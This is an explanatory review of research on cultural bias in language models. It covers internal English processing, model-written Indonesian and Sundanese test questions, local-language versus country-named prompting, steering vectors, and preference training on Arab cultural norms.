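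Post-training shifts different models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) looked at cases where a person's own preference conflicts with a cultural norm. Instruction tuning made Llama more likely to allow the preference, but made DeepSeek and Mistral models follow the norm more often.

### Do multilingual models work internally through English?

A multilingual model might also handle an Arabic question partly in English and pick up Western associations on the way. Evidence for an English step comes from looking inside models. A model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which revises the list of numbers that represents a token. Normally only the last list becomes a prediction, but researchers can apply the same conversion earlier, a technique called the logit lens:

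p = softmax(W h)

Here h is the list of numbers at a given layer, W turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) used this method on Llama 2 while it translated the French word "fleur" into Chinese. The middle layers favoured the English word "flower" before the last layers switched to the correct Chinese character.

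Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, found a similar pattern for French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. They also steered the models' output by adding numbers to the internal states, which worked better when the numbers came from English text than from text in the language of the conversation. This intervention is stronger evidence than the logit lens alone that English shapes the models' internal processing, but Schut and colleagues did not test Arabic.

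The amount of English found in a model's internal processing depends on the measurement method. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied different methods to the same internal states, for languages including Arabic. The logit lens found much more English than a method that matches each state to the language whose typical states it most resembles. English was also less prominent in models with stronger multilingual abilities than in Llama 2. Instruction tuning produced little shift toward English, so it may make answers more American without making the internal processing more English. Bayazit and colleagues had no independent way to tell which method was right.

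An internal English step would contribute to the Western tilt only if it brought Western content with it. The closest evidence comes from *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024), a study of models built for Japanese. It reports that, on questions related to culture, the middle layers first produced answers that fitted the culture of the model's internal language. None of these studies tested whether reducing a model's internal use of English made its Arabic answers less Western. Internal English also can't be the main reason for the tilt in models such as AraBERT, which learned from Arabic text alone.

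## Can models write questions that reflect daily life in Indonesian and Sundanese?

Models can write questions about daily life in Indonesia, but these tend to be more general than the ones local people write, and many of the Sundanese ones contain language errors. Putri and colleagues found this in late 2023 with GPT-4 Turbo. Some newer models write regional-language stories that native speakers find as local as those written by people, but the models still get facts wrong.

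The Arab studies mostly tested how models answer questions or complete sentences that people had written. When a model writes the questions, gaps in its knowledge can spread, because developers use model-written questions to train and test other models. If those questions cover only what is widely known, a model trained on them learns little about local life, and a model tested on them looks more knowledgeable than it is. The same concern applies to the training and preference data that developers create for Arabic models.

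### Three ways of making questions

Directly translating CommonsenseQA, the English test that mentions snow and American names, would not have suited Indonesia, so Putri and colleagues compared three other methods. One method was to adapt existing questions. They picked about 2,000 of the test's roughly 12,000 multiple-choice questions whose subject, names or places didn't fit Indonesia, and had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite them in Indonesian. A question about where it is impossible to find koalas became one about orangutans, and the option "Siberia" became the Sahara. They then used Google Translate to translate the Indonesian versions into Sundanese.

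Six native speakers of each language wrote questions based on 150 concepts in each of five categories: food, places, culture, history and activities. Every concept got one question from each of two writers, for a total of about 1,500 questions per language. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote questions in both languages from the same concepts.

The instructions to GPT-4 Turbo were always in English, even for questions in Sundanese, so the study can't show whether instructions in the local language would have produced questions that better reflect local life. It also measures knowledge and fluency, not values. A separate test, *Pancasila-Dilemmas* (2026), measures values using dilemmas based on Pancasila, Indonesia's state philosophy.

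### Komodo dragons and an eagle that doesn't exist

The researchers checked 158 of the adapted questions in each language, starting with each question's central concept. In Indonesian, 95.57% of the concepts were real and relevant, but about three-quarters, such as "tower", had needed little more than translation. Of the 19 that needed a major change, GPT-4 Turbo handled 16 well, for example by replacing snow with volcanic ashfall.

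GPT-4 Turbo also reused the same replacements. It replaced "beaver" with "komodo", and Komodo dragons appear so often that they skew the adapted set. Putri and colleagues suggest that the model knew too little about Indonesia, or found no direct equivalent and used one standard substitute. The set therefore covers less than would be expected from 1,855 questions per language. Komodo dragons are also an odd choice for a test of everyday knowledge, since they live on only a few Indonesian islands.

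Adapting English questions directly into Sundanese went much worse. In a preliminary run, 90% of the samples contained errors, and about half of the errors were fabrications. For "bald eagle", GPT-4 Turbo gave the Javan hawk-eagle, a real bird, in Indonesian. In Sundanese it gave "garuda puspa", literally "eagle flower", which doesn't exist. The researchers therefore used Google Translate for the Sundanese versions, so the results for those questions partly depend on its quality in 2023.

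### How many questions were free of errors?

The researchers also checked 300 of the questions GPT-4 Turbo wrote in each language. They marked a question as wrong if it had any error. The third column below excludes typing and formatting errors.

| Questions | No errors | No errors except slips | No errors in the answer options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted, Indonesian | 75.32% | 79% | 62.66% |
| Adapted, Sundanese | 15.19% | 23% | 38.61% |
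| Written by GPT-4 Turbo, Indonesian | 68.67% | 86% | 93.00% |
| Written by GPT-4 Turbo, Sundanese | 51.00% | 67% | 58.67% |

In Indonesian, the adapted questions did better than the model's own questions only because they had fewer small mistakes. In Sundanese, the questions the model wrote directly were far better by either measure. Translation errors spoiled 41.14% of the adapted Sundanese questions, and another 23.42% sounded unnatural.

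GPT-4 Turbo's own Sundanese was still unreliable. It phrased 18.00% of the questions awkwardly and used the wrong language in 6.67%, typically by including Indonesian words. In the answer options, the wrong language appeared 31.67% of the time. The Arab studies looked for the influence of English and the West, but a national language can also displace a regional one.

The human-written questions have no comparable error rate, because reviewers sent mistakes back for correction before the researchers released the questions. The first drafts also had problems. One asked which type of restaurant is the most famous worldwide. Another gave "accompany friends or relatives" as what people usually do at a train station, and treated getting on and off trains as a wrong answer. The study therefore compares carefully checked human work with model output that had passed only automatic filters.

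### General questions and local ones

Putri and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 Turbo had adequate general knowledge of Indonesian and Sundanese life, but that its questions were not as culturally "deep" as the human ones. They didn't have anyone score depth. They based this judgement on a comparison of vocabulary and on reading questions about the same concepts side by side, such as these:

| Concept | GPT-4 Turbo's question | Human question |
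|---|---|---|
| Crackers | What is their usual main ingredient? | What are *rambak* crackers made of? (Animal skin) |
| Harvest | What do people usually do when the season arrives? (Pick the crops) | What do villagers do after a successful harvest? (Hold a *syukuran*, a thanksgiving gathering) |
| Era | Which era began with the end of the Cold War? | How long did Indonesia's New Order last? (32 years) |
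| Mountain | Where are mountains usually located? (In highlands) | What is Indonesia's highest mountain? |

The examples are more persuasive than the vocabulary counts. The human-written questions contained 8,596 different words and GPT-4 Turbo's contained 6,677, but there were a third more human-written questions, which would have enlarged their vocabulary anyway. The model's more local questions weren't always better. One asked which dance comes from Bali and accepted only Kecak, although Pendet, another of the options, is also Balinese.

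Most of these model-written questions are culturally generic rather than Western, like most of GPT-4o's free responses to neutral Arabic sentences. The Arab evidence comes mostly from comparing Arab answers with Western ones, but these questions show that a model can also under-represent a culture without substituting another.

Before choosing GPT-4 Turbo, Putri and colleagues compared it with Merak, an open-weight model built for Indonesian. GPT-4 Turbo's questions won 89.5% of the comparisons. Merak often generated questions with obvious answers, such as whether corn is edible. Its questions were also occasionally about the United States, including one about who led the first American presidential election campaign. Merak was built on MistralOrca, a mainly English model, so although the researchers call it monolingual, its results, like AceGPT's, aren't evidence about training on one language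 alone.

### Which questions were harder to answer?

The researchers then tested a range of models on the questions. OpenAI's models did best, averaging about 80% across all the test questions. Merak had the highest Indonesian score among the open-weight models but didn't beat GPT-3.5. Scores were generally 10 to 20 percentage points lower in Sundanese. The drop was particularly clear for Merak and smaller for Aya, whose training text included Sundanese.

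Models generally scored higher on GPT-4 Turbo's questions than on the human-written ones:

- MistralOrca had an especially large advantage on the model-written questions.
- Aya did much worse on the human-written questions, which Putri and colleagues attribute to its heavy use of translated training data.
- OpenAI's models showed a smaller difference, and the gap tended to narrow as models improved.

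The researchers take MistralOrca's result as a sign that a model can answer GPT-4 Turbo's questions without specific training in Indonesian. But MistralOrca's developers tuned it on data from GPT-4, so it may also have learned GPT-4's phrasing. Either way, a high score on model-written questions is weak evidence of local knowledge. The models found questions about food harder than those about activities and places, probably because the internet covers food less well.

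Multiple-choice questions also overstated the models' ability. GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered about 90% of the human-written Indonesian questions when given answer options, but only 75% of a sample of 100 without them. Most of its wrong answers were too general. When asked in Indonesian which dishes people eat with chopsticks, it listed Japanese, Korean and Chinese food and left out Indonesian dishes such as *mie ayam* (chicken noodles). When asked where there are many villas, it named Bali, Tuscany and Provence.

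Neither question mentioned Indonesia, so these answers are wrong only if a model should infer the country from the language. In a clearer mistake, GPT-4 Turbo said that people don't usually sing during the moment of silence at Indonesian flag ceremonies, although a song is compulsory.

Newer systems still do worse in Sundanese than in Indonesian. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026), research teams competed to answer human-written questions about everyday life in more than 30 language-culture pairs. On short-answer questions, two teams each scored 73.2% in Indonesian but 50.8% and 49.2% in Sundanese. A third team scored 100% in Indonesian and 96.2% in Sundanese, but these questions had been public since 2024, and the organisers think it plausible that developers had trained some models on them.

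Scoring could explain part of the gap, because the organisers required answers to match an accepted answer exactly, after adjusting for word forms. In Persian, one team's answers scored 18 percentage points higher with human judges than with automatic scoring.

### Newer model-written stories and questions

More recent results differ for regional languages. *Synthetic Data Generation for Culturally Nuanced Commonsense Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages* (Pranida, Genadi and Koto, 2025) compared different kinds of five-sentence stories in Sundanese and Javanese. Native speakers judged 50 stories of each kind in each language. The table shows the percentage that both judges considered correct or culturally relevant.

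| Stories | Sundanese, correct | Sundanese, relevant | Javanese, correct | Javanese, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 100% | 96% | 100% | 66% |
| Written by GPT-4o | 80% | 96% | 96% | 68% |
| Written by Claude 3 Opus | 86% | 92% | 92% | 74% |
| Translated, then corrected by people | 100% | 14% | 100% | 18% |

The two models' stories were as relevant as those written by people but contained more mistakes, especially in Sundanese. Weaker models did much worse, and none of the stories by the open-weight model Mixtral counted as correct. The translated stories confirm and strengthen the earlier finding about adaptation. Few seemed specifically Sundanese or Javanese, even though they were translated from Indonesian rather than English and native speakers had replaced names and foods with local ones.

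This doesn't show that the models matched people on cultural depth. A story can be judged relevant without being as specific as naming *rambak* crackers instead of just crackers, and the models had local example stories to imitate. Imperfect stories can still be useful for training. A small model trained on GPT-4o's stories chose the correct story ending 72.7% of the time, compared with 69.4% for one trained on machine-translated stories and 50% for guessing.

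The errors return when models write harder questions. In *No Shortcuts to Culture*, Permadi, Tan and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rewrite human-written questions about 11 Indonesian provinces by replacing the province's name with a clue. For example, one question refers to North Sumatra as the region where people perform the Tor-tor dance. Of 3,000 questions they checked, 57% were acceptable, while 26% had serious faults such as stating something false or giving away the answer.

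People can repair or discard bad drafts, but that reduces the savings. Putri and colleagues spent just over $3,000 on their human-written questions, and suggest having people revise model drafts as a cheaper alternative. For *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge in more than 100 languages, 16 groups of researchers began with model-written drafts. The two groups that reported how many they kept used only 14.6% and 22.0%. Researchers can also give a model better source material. *Injecting Knowledge from Social Science Journals to Improve Indonesian Cultural Understanding* (2026) draws cultural facts from academic articles.

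After filtering their questions, Permadi and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 81% to 82% of the Indonesian versions correctly, compared with 70% for three native speakers. People averaged 84% on questions about Bali, West Java and Central Java but 65% on questions about provinces far from the country's economic and political centre, such as Papua and Aceh. The strongest models' scores fell less, from 86% to 77%. Local knowledge doesn't automatically extend to the whole country. This also matters for the earlier study, whose 12 question writers all came from Java and Bali.

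The models still tended to choose famous customs over ordinary ones. For a casual meal out in Aceh, they picked an elaborate ceremonial curry instead of *sate matang*, an everyday grilled meat dish.

In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write statements about daily life in five countries, in English and in each country's main language. For Indonesia, native speakers judged 81.0% of the English statements correct, compared with 70.7% of the Indonesian ones. About 40% of the statements in each language were specific to Indonesia, and the same share of English statements about England were specific to England.

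The difference was much larger for Egypt, where 56.9% of the English statements but only 13.4% of the Arabic ones were specific to the country. But when Tonga and colleagues added the statements to prompts as examples, the Arabic ones raised other models' scores on a test of Arab culture by an average of 0.4 points, while the English ones lowered them by 0.7.

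## Does asking in the local language bring back local norms?

Asking in the local language brings back some local norms, but models usually describe a population's values better when the prompt names the country, even in English. For facts about local life, the local language can be the better choice if the model handles it well enough. Several studies have compared switching the language, naming the culture and doing both.

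### Switching the language or naming the culture

*LLMs and Cultural Values* makes the most direct comparison. It put 63 questions from the VSM 2013 and the World Values Survey to ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, in 11 languages, each paired with a country, such as Arabic with Egypt. One prompt, in the local language, asked the model to reply from the perspective of "a human". Another, in the same language, asked it to reply as someone from the paired country, such as an Egyptian. A third made that second request in English.

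The researchers also tried prompts with no perspective, but left them out of the main analysis because models sometimes answered as machines. When asked how important leisure is, GPT-4 sometimes chose "not at all important" and explained that an AI doesn't need leisure time.

For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' answers for the 11 countries and the average answers of people there. A high correlation means the models reproduced the differences between countries. For the VSM, they used the six dimension scores, whose unknown constants don't affect a correlation across countries.

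| Prompt | VSM | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, "a human" | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language, culture named | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English, culture named | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Naming the culture in an English prompt worked much better than switching to the local language, and doing both gave worse results than naming the culture in English alone. This order was the same for all ten models on both questionnaires.

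Answers to the VSM questions varied more between countries when only the language changed than when only the named culture changed. The average coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.21 for language and 0.15 for named culture. But most of the variation from language was unrelated to real differences between populations. Translation may be partly responsible, since the translated questions don't all mean quite the same thing.

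Some of the models' default answers were hard to shift with any prompt. People's views on whether homosexuality is justifiable vary widely between countries, with a coefficient of variation of 0.59. The coefficient for the models' answers was 0.10 when only the language changed and 0.29 when the English prompt named the culture. In most cases, the models rated homosexuality as highly justifiable.

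*LLMs and Cultural Values* appeared in a journal in July 2026, but the researchers queried the models between November 2024 and April 2025, so the results don't cover the strongest current models.

### How closely the answers match one country

Users may care more about how well a model describes their own country than about differences between 11 countries. The researchers also correlated the models' answers with those of people in each country across up to 23 World Values Survey questions. The English "human" prompt gives the models' default answers in that language, so all four combinations are available. The table shows the results for seven of the countries.

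| Country | English, no culture named | Local language, no culture named | English, culture named | Local language, culture named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Iran | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| India | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| China | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Brazil | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Japan | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Germany | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
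| Average | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

By this measure, the local language helps more. It improved the default match for every country except Germany, and for India it worked slightly better than naming the culture in English. Using the local language and naming the culture together gave the best match for India, China, Brazil and Japan, but not for Egypt, Iran or Germany. The researchers' conclusion that combining the two is no better than naming the culture in English therefore holds for differences between countries, but not for every country.

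Prompting in Arabic alone left the models' answers far from Egyptian opinion. Their answers to the Arabic "human" prompt correlated at 0.26 with Egyptians' answers and at 0.69 with both Germans' and Americans'. When the Arabic prompt asked for an Egyptian's perspective, the models' answers still correlated more with Germans' (0.51) and Americans' (0.53) than with Egyptians' (0.41).

Naming Egypt in English moved the answers further from German opinion (0.39), but the answers matched Iranians (0.67) better than Egyptians (0.48). The models may have drawn on a general picture of a religious, conservative society instead of knowledge of Egypt. The comparison isn't exact, because Iranians answered two questions that interviewers in Egypt left out.

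### Stronger evidence for the local language

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, found that switching from English to the local language brought models' answers closer to survey responses in over 82% of 240 comparisons. They had eight models give a percentage for each answer option on 144 World Values Survey questions, covering ten countries and eight languages, and compared these with the percentages of people who chose each option. They scored alignment as 1 minus the scaled Wasserstein distance, so 1 is a perfect match.

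The table shows their results for China and Germany, first averaged over all eight models and then for GPT-5 alone.

| Prompt | China, average | China, GPT-5 | Germany, average | Germany, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no country | 0.812 | 0.835 | 0.841 | 0.883 |
| Local language, no country | 0.837 | 0.860 | 0.861 | 0.880 |
| English, country named | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.861 | 0.913 |
| Local language, country named | 0.859 | 0.898 | 0.877 | 0.913 |

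On average, naming the country in the prompt and switching to the local language were equally effective, and combining them worked better than either alone. For GPT-5, however, naming the country helped much more than switching the language, and once the prompt named the country, the local language added almost nothing.

The average results seem to contradict *LLMs and Cultural Values*, but the two studies measured different things. If prompting in another language made a model's answers less extreme, those answers could move closer to the opinions of many populations without reflecting how the populations differ. That would improve the scores in Liu and colleagues' study but not the correlations across countries measured in *LLMs and Cultural Values*. The prompts also differed, since Liu and colleagues included five example answers in every prompt and translated those too.

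They did not test Arabic prompts. When prompted in English with no country named, DeepSeek-R1 matched Egypt worst, with a score of 0.786 compared with 0.897 for the United States. Libya, Jordan and China were also among the six worst matches out of 66 countries and territories.

### Models made in China

DeepSeek's poor match with China suggests that a developer's location doesn't determine a model's values. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025) tested this by giving the VSM to two DeepSeek models and four OpenAI models in English and Chinese. The prompts either named no country or told the model to answer for the United States or China. Luther and Brown collected 20 complete sets of answers for each combination.

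DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 stayed closer to the published American scores than to the Chinese ones under all six prompts, even when told in Chinese to answer for China. GPT-5 also closely matched the American scores by default and never came near the Chinese ones. The older GPT-4 was closer to the Chinese scores when prompted in English without a named country.

Because these distances depend on the VSM constants, comparisons between prompts are more reliable than claims about which country a model most resembles. Across the six models, the average distance from China's score on each dimension was:

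- 37 points in English with no country named
- 32 points in Chinese with no country named
- 26 points in English with China named
- 29 points in Chinese with China named

Naming China in an English prompt again helped more than switching to Chinese, and doing both was slightly worse than naming China in English alone. Liu and colleagues, however, found that using Chinese added to the benefit of naming China, so the evidence on combining the two is mixed even for the same country.

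### Does better language skill help?

If local-language prompts work poorly because models are less fluent in those languages, more fluent models should match local values better. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese, using three of Google's Gemma models and three OpenAI models. They asked each model to imagine surveying a group of people about a topic, without saying where those people lived. They then compared the shares of imaginary and real respondents in favour.

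Among the Gemma models, those that scored better on language tests matched local values more closely in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this was true only in English. The relationship was too weak to distinguish from zero in Danish and Portuguese, and negative in Dutch. Language skill therefore doesn't reliably predict cultural alignment, although three models per family are too few to show why the families differed.

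Consistency was a better predictor than language skill of how closely a model's answers matched a population's values. Part of this link follows from the method, since answers that change randomly from one attempt to the next can't correlate strongly with any population's values. The models were less consistent than human survey samples, especially outside English, which may be one reason local-language prompts produce so much unhelpful variation.

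The tilt toward American values also depended on the language. Five of the six models matched American values better than local ones in Dutch, three did in Danish, and none did in Portuguese. Results in one language therefore don't reliably carry over to another, even within Europe.

### When the question leaves the place unstated

Questions with factual answers can show whether a model treats the language as a clue to the user's location. Mor-Lan and colleagues put 44 such questions, on subjects such as laws, dates and measurements, to 32 models. An American answer isn't always a mistake, because two countries can have the same rule. The researchers therefore calculated

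American bias = share of responses that include the American answer − share expected by coincidence

In the languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses, compared with 26% expected by coincidence. The average bias was therefore 24 percentage points, ranging from about zero for Falcon 3, a model from the United Arab Emirates, to 42 points for Grok 4.

Asking in the local language often brought up local facts, but it didn't stop the model from giving American ones. In 17.5% of all responses, the model gave a correct local answer but added the American one without being asked. In 6.5%, it gave the American answer instead of the local one. In another 8.7%, several countries shared the language and the model preferred an answer that matched the American one.

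When several countries share a language, prompting in it can also bring back the norms of the wrong country. In French, the models gave France's answers more often than expected and those of Haiti, Congo and Mali less often. In Spanish, they favoured Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras and Bolivia. They generally favoured countries with larger populations. The same problem would arise in Arabic.

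### How much a few words of context add

Veselovsky and colleagues measured how much better models did when an English prompt named the country than when only the prompt's language hinted at it. They used questions in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali with two options, one American and one from the other country. Some asked for a likely name or city, and others were about customs and everyday life. They asked every question with the options in both orders.

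The gap was usually more than 10 percentage points and generally smaller for larger models. It was 37 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 20 for the 70B version. The largest gap, 68 points, was for Aya 8B in Bengali, even though its developers built the model to be multilingual.

When no country was stated, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names. Asking where the user lives can be more helpful than guessing, but on this test a refusal counts against the model.

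Adding one word associated with the culture, such as a local dish, city or currency, greatly reduced the gap for all the models, so the context didn't need to name a country. This resembles the CAMeL result that a few examples of Arab items worked better than the label "[Arab]". A user who mentions paying in Turkish lira may already have given the model enough context.

### Changing the model's internal state

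The researchers then looked for where in a model this context takes effect. They used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one prompt into another. For example, an English prompt might ask for a common name and offer "1. George" and "2. Sergey", while a Russian version labels the same options A and B.

If copying the state from the Russian prompt makes the model answer "B" to the English one, it has only copied the answer. If the model answers "2", it has picked up the preference for a Russian name and applied it to the English options. In Gemma 2 9B, this second kind of answer was most common when the researchers copied the state at certain middle-to-late layers. The same layers mattered whether the original prompt named the country or only used its language, but the effect was weaker with language alone.

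Veselovsky and colleagues also tried to produce the effect without adding any words. They averaged the model's internal states over prompts with a line such as "I live in Turkey", and again over the same prompts without it. The difference between the two averages is a steering vector:

v = mean(h with country) − mean(h without country)

Here h is the internal state at a given layer. While the model was answering a prompt with no country in it, they added the vector to h:

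new h = h + αv

The number α controls the strength of the push. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B chose the local option. For the column headed "Vector from other countries", the researchers averaged the vectors of every country in the study except the one they were testing.

| Country | Language only | Vector from other countries | Country's own vectors | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
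| Bangladesh | 62.1% | 68.4% | 77.7% | 88.3% |
| France | 59.7% | 63.8% | 67.2% | 89.5% |
| Russia | 55.1% | 69.1% | 74.4% | 85.8% |
| Turkey | 56.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% | 91.3% |

Guessing would give 50%, so prompting in the local language alone did only a little better than chance for Russia and Turkey. Steering recovered between a quarter and just under two-thirds of the improvement from naming the country. The prompts contained no new facts about the country, so the model must already have encoded the knowledge that steering brought out.

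The vector from other countries is harder to interpret because it may encode something like "answer for the place where people speak this language", or it may just push the model away from the American option. Veselovsky and colleagues found a similar improvement with options from several cultures, which makes the second explanation less likely, but they consider the evidence preliminary.

### More local, but more uniform

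Naming the culture can make a model's free writing less varied. Veselovsky and colleagues had models write 30 stories for each of 24 prompts and measured how similar in meaning the stories were to one another. For Gemma 2 9B, naming the country raised the average similarity from 0.337 to 0.368. For GPT-4o, it rose only from 0.317 to 0.324, little more than the measurement uncertainty.

A language model acting as a judge also rated the stories as more stereotyped when the prompt named the country. *LLMs and Cultural Values* describes similar caricatures in survey answers. When asked to think of an ideal job as a Dutch person, Gemini described organising bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. When answering as a Russian, Llama sometimes began with "Comrade".

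Steering raised the similarity score less than naming the country did. In Turkish, the score was 0.396 with no country named, 0.434 with Turkey named and 0.411 with steering. The judge also rated the steered stories as less stereotyped and more faithful to the culture than stories from prompts that named the country. No people from these cultures rated the stories, so the finding about stereotypes is tentative. Steering also requires access to a model's internal states, which ordinary chatbot users don't have.

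### Local knowledge behind weaker language skill

The prompt's language can affect which facts a model gets right, even when the prompt names the country. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate two effects that can work in opposite directions. A model may understand English better, but it may have learned local facts mainly from text in the local language.

They tested about 80 models in 13 languages, including Arabic, on general multiple-choice questions, which needed no local knowledge, and cultural ones, which came mostly from regional tests and exams. The models answered both kinds in English and in the local language. The researchers then used a difference-in-differences design, which compares one difference with another. The scores below are invented.

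| | English | Arabic | Arabic minus English |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 1.5 | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| Cultural questions | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

This model does worse in Arabic on both kinds of question, so a simple comparison would favour English. But switching to Arabic costs it 0.8 points on general questions and only 0.2 on cultural ones. If general questions measure language skill, something about Arabic must be making up the other 0.6 points on cultural questions:

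−0.2 − (−0.8) = 0.6

Zhang and colleagues attribute this remainder to better access to cultural knowledge. They couldn't use raw percentages, because one set of questions might be harder than the other, so they estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty together:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is 0.6 points higher, the chance is about 65%.

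In the main comparison, every model did worse on general questions in the local language, by an average of 0.79 points, enough to reduce a 50% chance of success to about 31%. On cultural questions, models did better in the local language for Chinese (by 0.48 points) and French (0.42), but worse or about the same for most others. After the researchers subtracted the general language penalty, the local language had an advantage in 98% of the combinations of model and language.

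In the raw results, two models from the United Arab Emirates did 0.82 points better on cultural questions in Arabic than in English, while the other models did 0.12 points worse on average. Four leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better in the local language in most of the 13 languages. Their language penalty was small enough for this advantage to show without correction.

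The design could exaggerate the advantage. The general questions came from an English test and were translated into the local languages, while the cultural questions came from local-language sources and Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English. If translation makes questions harder, or if models saw the originals during training, models will do better on general questions in English and on cultural questions in the local language, even if they can access their knowledge equally well in both. Native speakers checked the cultural translations, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

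### Why English helps in some tests and hurts in others

These results are easier to reconcile if we separate values, knowledge and language skill. Answers to questions about values depend on whose values the model describes. Naming the country specifies this, while the prompt's language only hints at it, and only vaguely for Arabic or Spanish, which are spoken in many countries. This is why an English prompt about Egyptians can produce more typically Egyptian answers than an Arabic prompt that doesn't specify a group.

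Zhang and colleagues named the country in their cultural questions in both languages, so their results show which language works better once the setting is clear. They don't show that a model will assume an Egyptian setting when someone writes in Arabic. Veselovsky and colleagues did not state the setting in their local-language prompts, and found that models often failed to use what they had learned about that setting.

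The best prompt language may also depend on the kind of knowledge needed. Local law, history and school subjects are often best covered in the local language, while comparisons of national values may be better covered in English, in survey reports, journalism and business guides. *LLMs and Cultural Values* cites Kharchenko and colleagues' suggestion that models may have learned about cultural differences largely through English, from an outsider's point of view. That would explain why English prompts that name a culture succeed and why windmills and tulips appear in answers, but none of these studies traced the answers back to the training text.

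A model's skill in a language can hide or outweigh either kind of knowledge. This may be why Arabic prompts helped GPT-3.5, but not Llama 2, to match Egyptians. In CAMeL-2, models found Arab place names more easily in English passages. That is an advantage in reading the text and doesn't mean that they express more Arab values in English.

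## What makes models follow local norms better, and at what cost?

Training a model on examples of preferred and discouraged behaviour usually brings its answers closer to Arab norms. The gains vary with the model, the method and the language, and some training makes a model's Arabic less fluent. Several small Arabic-centred models beat general models of similar size on questions about Arab culture, but large general models score highest in studies that tested both kinds.

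### What the training examples contain

The largest collection of such examples is ARABPREF, which Liang and colleagues released in 2026. It covers 200 topics, such as greetings, tipping and where to sit in a taxi, across the 22 countries of the Arab League. Its 31,060 training examples, half in English and half in Modern Standard Arabic, each consist of a question, a preferred behaviour and a discouraged one. For a question about gifts when visiting a family in Egypt, the preferred behaviour is to bring something small, such as pastries or fruit, and the discouraged one is to arrive empty-handed or bring something extravagant.

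Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote these pairs from the travel advice and database entries that Liang and colleagues gathered. Annotators checked the test pairs but not the training pairs. They accepted all 329 English test pairs for Egypt, but only 51 of 137 for Djibouti and 32 of 144 for Somalia. If the training pairs have similar error rates, a model trained on them will learn many false norms about Djibouti and Somalia.

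Two earlier datasets relied more on people. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. Some came from existing datasets, and native speakers wrote others after reading social media posts about culture shock, which often mention things that locals take for granted. Native speakers then rated answers from nine models from 1 to 10, and the highest- and lowest-rated answers to a question became a training pair. Only 644 of the training questions are in Arabic.

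For *Palm*, Alwajih, El Mekki and colleagues (2025) had 44 researchers write 17,411 instructions and answers in Modern Standard Arabic and ten dialects. Palm has no examples of answers to avoid, so a model can only learn from it by imitation. It also covers some countries thinly. Eleven countries and a general category supply 92% of the instructions, and seven countries, including Iraq, Somalia and Djibouti, had no local contributors.

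### Three training methods

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the preferred answer, much as initial training teaches it to reproduce ordinary text. SFT does not use the discouraged answer.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses both answers. It starts from how much training has changed the probability of an answer y:

r(y) = log(P_new(y) / P_old(y))

It then adjusts the model to reduce

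loss = −log σ(β × (r(preferred) − r(discouraged)))

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting that Liang and colleagues fixed at 0.1. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the answer about pastries and halved that of the answer about arriving empty-handed. The two values of r are 0.69 and −0.69, so the difference is 1.39 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63. Widening the difference further would reduce it more.

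*Kahneman–Tversky optimisation* (KTO) needs only individual answers labelled as desirable or undesirable, so developers can use it when they have ratings but no matched pairs. Training pushes r above a baseline for desirable answers and below it for undesirable ones. Liang and colleagues split each of their pairs into two labelled answers.

### How much did training help?

Liang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and the Arabic-centred Jais 7B. GPT-4o rated the models' answers from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness, general quality and literacy (fluency and grammar). The table shows the scores for cultural appropriateness.

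| Training | Llama, Arabic | Llama, English | Qwen, Arabic | Qwen, English | Jais, Arabic | Jais, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 3.23 | 3.89 | 3.41 | 3.40 | 3.41 |
| Palm, SFT | 3.36 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 4.02 | 3.26 | 3.18 |
| CARE, DPO | 3.24 | 3.85 | 4.21 | 4.28 | 3.36 | 3.99 |
| ARABPREF, DPO | 3.49 | 3.78 | 4.01 | 4.26 | 4.24 | 4.33 |
| ARABPREF, KTO | 3.50 | 3.95 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 3.62 | 3.42 |
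| ARABPREF and CARE, DPO | 3.76 | 3.78 | 4.27 | 4.38 | 4.28 | 4.39 |
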